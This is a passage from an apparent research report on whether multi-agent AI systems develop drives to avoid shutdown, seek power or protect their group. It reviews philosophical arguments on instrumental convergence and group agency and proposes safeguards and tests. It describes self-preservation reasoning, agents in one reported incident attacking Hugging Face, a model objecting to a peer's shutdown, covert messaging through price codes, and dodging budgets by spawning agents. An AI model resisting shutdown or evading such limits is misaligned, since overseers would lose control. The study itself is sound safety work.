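| Kind of agent | Does its goal reach into the future? | Can it foresee a shutdown and plan against it? | Can it pursue group aims? |
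|---|---|---|---|
| Reflex agent, such as a thermostat | No | No | No, though it can follow a protective rule that someone gave it |
| Short-horizon planner | A few steps | Only if the threat and the remedy are both close | Only against close threats to the group |
| Maximiser with an open-ended goal | Yes, without limit | Yes, if its model covers shutdown | Yes, if its model covers the group |
| Language-model agent without lasting memory | As far as its instructions do | Yes, within one run | Yes, if its prompt or messages describe the group |
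| Language-model agent with lasting memory | As far as its instructions and notes do | Yes, across runs | Yes, and it can keep track of the group over time |

Language models are trained on a lot of text about people switching off machines, so these agents rarely lack a concept of shutdown. They are more likely to lack a goal that shutdown would affect. For example, a chatbot that answers one question and then ends its run has almost no work that shutdown could interrupt.

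An agent needs lasting memory less to care about the future than to act on that concern. In the Hugging Face incident, some volunteers ran experiments whose results would reach the others only after the volunteers had stopped. But an agent without memory can't carry out a week-long plan unless it leaves notes for someone. In a group, another member can read those notes, so the group can have a lasting memory even if no member does.

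### How strong the tendency is

An agent that meets these conditions can have such a drive but may still be unlikely to act on it. Gallow, in *Instrumental Divergence*, asks what to expect from a rational superintelligent agent when nobody knows what it wants. He assumes that it is no more likely to favour one outcome than another. In a one-off choice between two options, it is then equally likely to prefer either, even if it would survive under only one, because it might want to survive or want not to. Some ordinary goals also give no reason to gather resources. An agent that wants only to fetch a quart of milk as soon as possible would delay the milk by stopping to gather them.

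Gallow finds three biases. The agent tends to favour choices that leave less to chance, keep its desires as they are, or lead to more choices later. For example, suppose it sees five prizes one at a time, and the game ends when it takes one. Each prize is equally likely to be its favourite, so it has an 80 per cent chance of passing up the first.

A preference for more choices can lead an agent to risk its own survival. In another of Gallow's examples, an agent can take a safe option, which ends the game, or play Russian roulette with a one-in-six chance of death. If it survives, it faces the same choice again. With at most nine rounds, there are ten possible plans, and only one takes the safe option at the start. An agent equally likely to adopt any of the ten will play at least once 90 per cent of the time.

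Gallow also warns that one choice may be more likely than another and still be unlikely. People who pick a number up to a billion are more likely to pick 500 million than 456,034, but few will pick either.

This last doubt can be much weaker for a group than for a lone agent. If any member can act alone, it takes only one that wants to protect the group, and a large group is more likely to contain such a member, just as it is more likely to contain one with a bad aim. If a majority has to approve, the doubt is stronger than for a lone agent. If the members are copies with the same desires, it is about as strong.

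Gallow's assumption of random desires also fits many groups poorly, because a developer who gives a group a shared goal knows what the group wants. If the goal is to win as many chess games as possible, the developer can work out how many wins each robot's survival adds, without averaging over other desires the robots might have had.

Gallow considers goal preservation the most plausible item on Bostrom's list, but *A timing problem for instrumental convergence* argues that rational agents have no tendency to preserve their goals. An agent that abandons a goal no longer has it, so it is not failing to take the means to a goal it has. This argument has less force in a group, whether or not it holds for a lone agent. When one member abandons the shared goal, the others still hold it and the change is a loss by the standard of that goal, so they have a reason to prevent it whatever that member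 now wants.

### Power within reach

In *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, the philosopher Christian Tarsney is more sympathetic to the idea of convergence. An agent can't influence what happens when it is off, and while running it could usually get the same result by doing nothing, so staying on adds options without removing any. Tarsney proves that an agent with unknown goals is more likely than not to choose a set of options that has been expanded in this way. Much of his disagreement with Gallow comes from his assumption that doing nothing is equivalent to being off, whereas Gallow lets the agent care about the difference for its own sake.

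The same reasoning supports expansion by a group that controls its members. If such a group can leave a new member idle without losing anything, it can still do everything it could do before. But a newcomer to a voting group has a vote, and a newcomer to a market has its own goal, so the others can't simply ignore it. Tarsney's argument therefore gives an orchestrator more reason to add members than an assembly.

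His proof that no measure of power can rank every pair of options rests on a simple trade-off. Suppose there are four outcomes and two jobs. One job lets an agent rule out any outcome it chooses, leaving the other three equally likely. The other lets it raise the chance of one outcome to a half, leaving each of the rest at a sixth.

| What the agent wants | Chance of success if it can rule out one outcome | Chance of success if it can favour one outcome |
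|---|---|---|
| Anything except one bad outcome | 100% | 83% |
| One particular outcome | 33% | 50% |

Suppose one job lets an agent avoid the worst outcomes and another lets it secure the best. An agent that is easy to please should take the first and one that is hard to please should take the second, so neither job gives more power for every goal. This trade-off disappears near absolute power, because an agent that can bring about any outcome can do both. In a multipolar world, where many parties hold some power and none can control everything, Tarsney thinks instrumental convergence may be of relatively little help in predicting what agents will do.

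An ordinary member of a group is in a multipolar world even if the group has no outside rivals. Tarsney's doubt therefore applies more strongly to such members than to a lone superintelligent agent. It applies less strongly to an orchestrator that could take over the group, and perhaps to the group as a whole, since many agents together may be able to gain a degree of control that none could gain alone.

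Tarsney also points out that one agent's power need not reduce another's. If several friends order a pizza and each would accept any topping another suggested, each has absolute power over the order. Similarly, any member of a group of very obedient agents can direct the group by asking. No member needs to seize control, but a single member with a bad aim can also direct the group.

### What the theorems leave unproved

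Thorstad's *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* separates three claims: that power would help with many goals, that many agents would therefore pursue it, and that they would pursue it so far that humanity permanently lost control of its future. Each claim is harder to establish than the one before. Money would help Thorstad with many of his goals, but he wouldn't rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also values fairness and other people's welfare. Such values raise c in the inequality kL > c.

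Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne make a similar point with an example already about groups. A state may seek power without destroying all its competitors, because it may give at least modest weight to the welfare of people in other countries.

Much of Thorstad's criticism concerns the theorem by Turner and colleagues, which compares how many reward functions favour shutdown with how many favour staying on. If a robot can settle in one of three rooms or be off, and each of these four states is equally likely to be its favourite, it has a 75 per cent chance of avoiding shutdown. Thorstad imagines replacing the off state with "Dreamland", a large set of harmless states, such as counting sheep. The robot can move between these states but never leave Dreamland. If Dreamland contains 97 states, each as likely to be the favourite as any of the three rooms, the robot has a 97 per cent chance of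 going there.

If this trick worked, developers could easily solve shutdown avoidance. If it failed because a sophisticated robot would see all the states in Dreamland as much the same, then the number of states was never a good guide to the robot's behaviour. This is a good objection to inferring probabilities from a count of states. But it doesn't help with a robot that wants to win chess games, because Dreamland has no chess, so the robot has the same reason to avoid Dreamland as to avoid being off.

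Thorstad also doubts that agents could easily have ended up with the swapped rewards on which the theorem relies. In his example, he values helping an old lady across the street at 1 and robbing her at −100. Someone could write down those numbers swapped, but that doesn't mean he was lucky to avoid having those values, since people learn their values and developers train their agents.

*What power-seeking theorems do not show* (Thorstad, 2024), an earlier version of the argument, lists two related problems. The theorems assume almost nothing about the people who design the agent. They also treat the agent as clever enough to overpower humanity but model it in a way that leaves it little ability to understand why it shouldn't.

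To show that language models grasp such reasons, Thorstad asked GPT-4o to imagine that its only aim was to cure cancer as fast as possible, then asked if it would give everyone tumours to speed up the research. It said it would not. This is weak evidence of what an agent would do with real tools, since the question made the right answer obvious. Moral understanding also doesn't always lead an agent to accept shutdown. In the Potter study, Claude Haiku 4.5 objected to a peer's shutdown on moral grounds.

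Thorstad also notes that the usual examples of goals that generalise badly come from very simple systems, such as an agent that learned to collect keys and ignore the chests they opened. OpenAI's account of the Hugging Face incident describes a case in much more capable models, where a habit of working together spread to settings in which the agents were supposed to work alone. That behaviour is still very far from an attempt to disempower humanity.

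Thorstad's doubt depends on an agent's other values, so it is weaker for groups that lose those values when they divide the work, as the teams in the AI Organizations study often did. It could be stronger for a group where any single member can stop a harmful plan. But current teams often ignore objections, so the decency of individual members is not yet good evidence of how a team will act.

### When a group is itself an agent

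The aims discussed so far belong to individual members, even when they concern the group. *Group Agency and Artificial Intelligence* (List, 2021) argues that some groups have aims of their own. It defines an intentional agent as something that represents how things are, represents how it would like them to be, and can act on both. Someone who believes there is tea in the kitchen, wants some and goes to get it is acting as an agent in this sense. The definition doesn't require a concern for survival, so a group could meet it without having any of the drives in this report.

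List counts a group as an agent if we need to treat it as one to explain its behaviour. Economists explain what a firm does by its pursuit of profit, and scholars of international relations explain what a state does by its interests. A crowd of pedestrians fails the test because giving the crowd a goal doesn't help explain what it does. Workers on strike also fail, even though they cooperate and may share intentions, because the individual workers still make the decisions. A group whose members disagree can still pass, since a firm can pursue profit even when its managers are in constant conflict.

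A swarm of 100 programs, each of which restarts any neighbour that has stopped, could recover from the loss of 30 members even though none of them represents the swarm. If the operator announced a shutdown for tomorrow, no program would do anything differently today. The restart rule explains everything the swarm does, so on List's test there is no need to attribute a goal to it. However, local rules don't always rule out a goal. Each neuron in a brain responds only to local signals, yet the brain can plan. A swarm might also plan if the signals between its members came to carry a model of the future.

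In a team run by an orchestrator, the orchestrator alone may meet all the conditions for a group-level drive. It has a list of the members and their current tasks, and it can start or stop them. The other agents only have to follow its assignments. An operator can therefore learn a lot about whether the team will protect itself by testing only the orchestrator.

At the other extreme, a market can fail to protect itself even when its survival would benefit every member. Suppose 100 trading agents each gain 1 unit if their exchange stays open, and any one of them could keep it open by giving up 5 units. The exchange is worth 100 units to them together, but an agent that cares only about its own gain won't give up 5 units to get 1. A little concern for the other members changes this. If an agent gives weight w to each of the other 99 members' gains, it should keep the exchange open when 1 +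 99w > 5, so w has to be only a little above 0.04.

The agents that attacked Hugging Face were closer to List's strikers than to a firm. They had coordinators and assignments, but nearly all the agents in the investigators' sample were seeking information to help with their own tasks. Their separate aims explain most of what the group did. A longer-lived group with a settled structure might need a different explanation.

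### A decision that most members oppose

A voting group can decide to protect itself even when most of its members oppose doing so. Suppose three agents must decide whether to protect their group from a planned shutdown. They agree that they should protect it only if the group is needed and protecting it is within their mandate.

| Member | The group is needed | Protecting it is within our mandate | Protect the group |
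|---|---|---|---|
| A | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| B | Yes | No | No |
| C | No | Yes | No |
| Majority | Yes | Yes | No |

If the agents vote on the conclusion, they decide two to one against protecting the group. If they vote on each premise and let the results decide, both premises pass two to one and the group protects itself, even though only member A favours that. Pettit's *Deliberative Democracy and the Discursive Dilemma* describes the same choice of voting method for human groups that debate before they vote.

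Groups have good reasons to vote on premises. A group that votes on everything by majority would hold that it is needed, that it may protect itself, and that these two facts are sufficient reason to act, yet still refuse to act. It couldn't explain its decision consistently, and a later decision that depended on the same premises might contradict this one.

The difference between the rules can grow with the size of the group. Suppose each member has a 60 per cent chance of accepting each premise, independently, so that on average 36 per cent of members accept both. A group of three protects itself 42 per cent of the time if it votes on the premises and 30 per cent if it votes on the conclusion. With 101 members, the figures are about 96 per cent and well under 1 per cent.

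Voting on premises doesn't always favour action. In *Groups with Minds of Their Own*, Pettit gives the example of three judges who must grant a retrial if the first trial used inadmissible evidence or a forced confession. One judge finds only inadmissible evidence, another finds only a forced confession and the third finds neither. Two of the three favour a retrial, but each premise is rejected by two votes to one. Similarly, if either being needed or having a mandate were enough to justify protection, voting on premises could leave a group unprotected even though most members wanted to protect it.

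Christian List and Philip Pettit use such cases in *Group Agency* (2011) to argue that a group's attitudes can differ from those of its members. *What Precedent Reveals About Group Agency* tests the idea on courts and concludes instead that the puzzle concerns how to design institutions and does not show that groups have minds. On either view, the operator faces the same practical problem, because the voting rule can produce a decision to resist shutdown that the operator could not predict by surveying the members.

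Role separation can lead to a vote on premises without anyone choosing it. If an orchestrator asks a planning agent whether the group is needed and a legal agent whether protection is within its mandate, then combines their answers, neither agent considers the conclusion. A simple safeguard is to require a separate vote on any action that affects the group's survival, and to act only if both the premises and the conclusion pass. In the example with 101 members, this keeps the chance of protection below 1 per cent. The operator could also have a person decide the question of the mandate.

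### Do bounded members make a bounded group?

Whether the limits on each agent in a bounded multi-agent system also limit the group depends on what the members can pool.

Twenty-four agents that each run for only an hour can pursue the same goal for a day if they run one after another and each leaves notes for the next. If nothing useful carries over between runs, each agent starts from the beginning, and the group gets no further than its best member can in an hour.

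Shared memory has a similar effect, but it doesn't remove every limit. Suppose each agent can read 10 pages at a time and the group keeps a file of 1,000 pages. The group may still fail at a problem that requires comparing all the pages at once, much as the professor's agent failed to arrange the staff meeting when it couldn't combine its conversations. A shared file can also give members a representation of the group that they would otherwise lack. If the file lists all the agents and mentions a planned shutdown, any member that reads it knows how the shutdown would affect the group.

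Members of a group can combine their permissions if they can communicate. An interface that passes on only a price makes this harder, but may not prevent it if the interface stays open for long. A four-digit price can take 10,000 values, so it can carry about 13 bits. By using prices as a code, two agents could send a text of 1,000 characters, at 8 bits each, in about 600 messages. They would first have to agree on the code, which might be easier for copies of the same model. The developer could reduce the risk by rounding prices, limiting the number of messages or replacing the agents regularly.

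Shared tools can make limits on individual agents almost useless. A budget for each agent does not restrict a group whose members can start new agents with fresh budgets, unless each new budget comes out of the parent agent's. A shared bank account or file server creates a similar problem if members can take turns using it.

A group of agents with narrow skills may lack a survival drive if no member or combination of members connects a threat to the group with a way to prevent it. Testing the members separately can't establish this. A tester could instead give the same agents private notes in one trial and shared notes in another. In both trials, the tester would tell them that the operator will shut the group down in a week, after all of them will have stopped running. If the agents prepare for the shutdown only when they share notes, narrow individual skills were not enough to limit the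 group.
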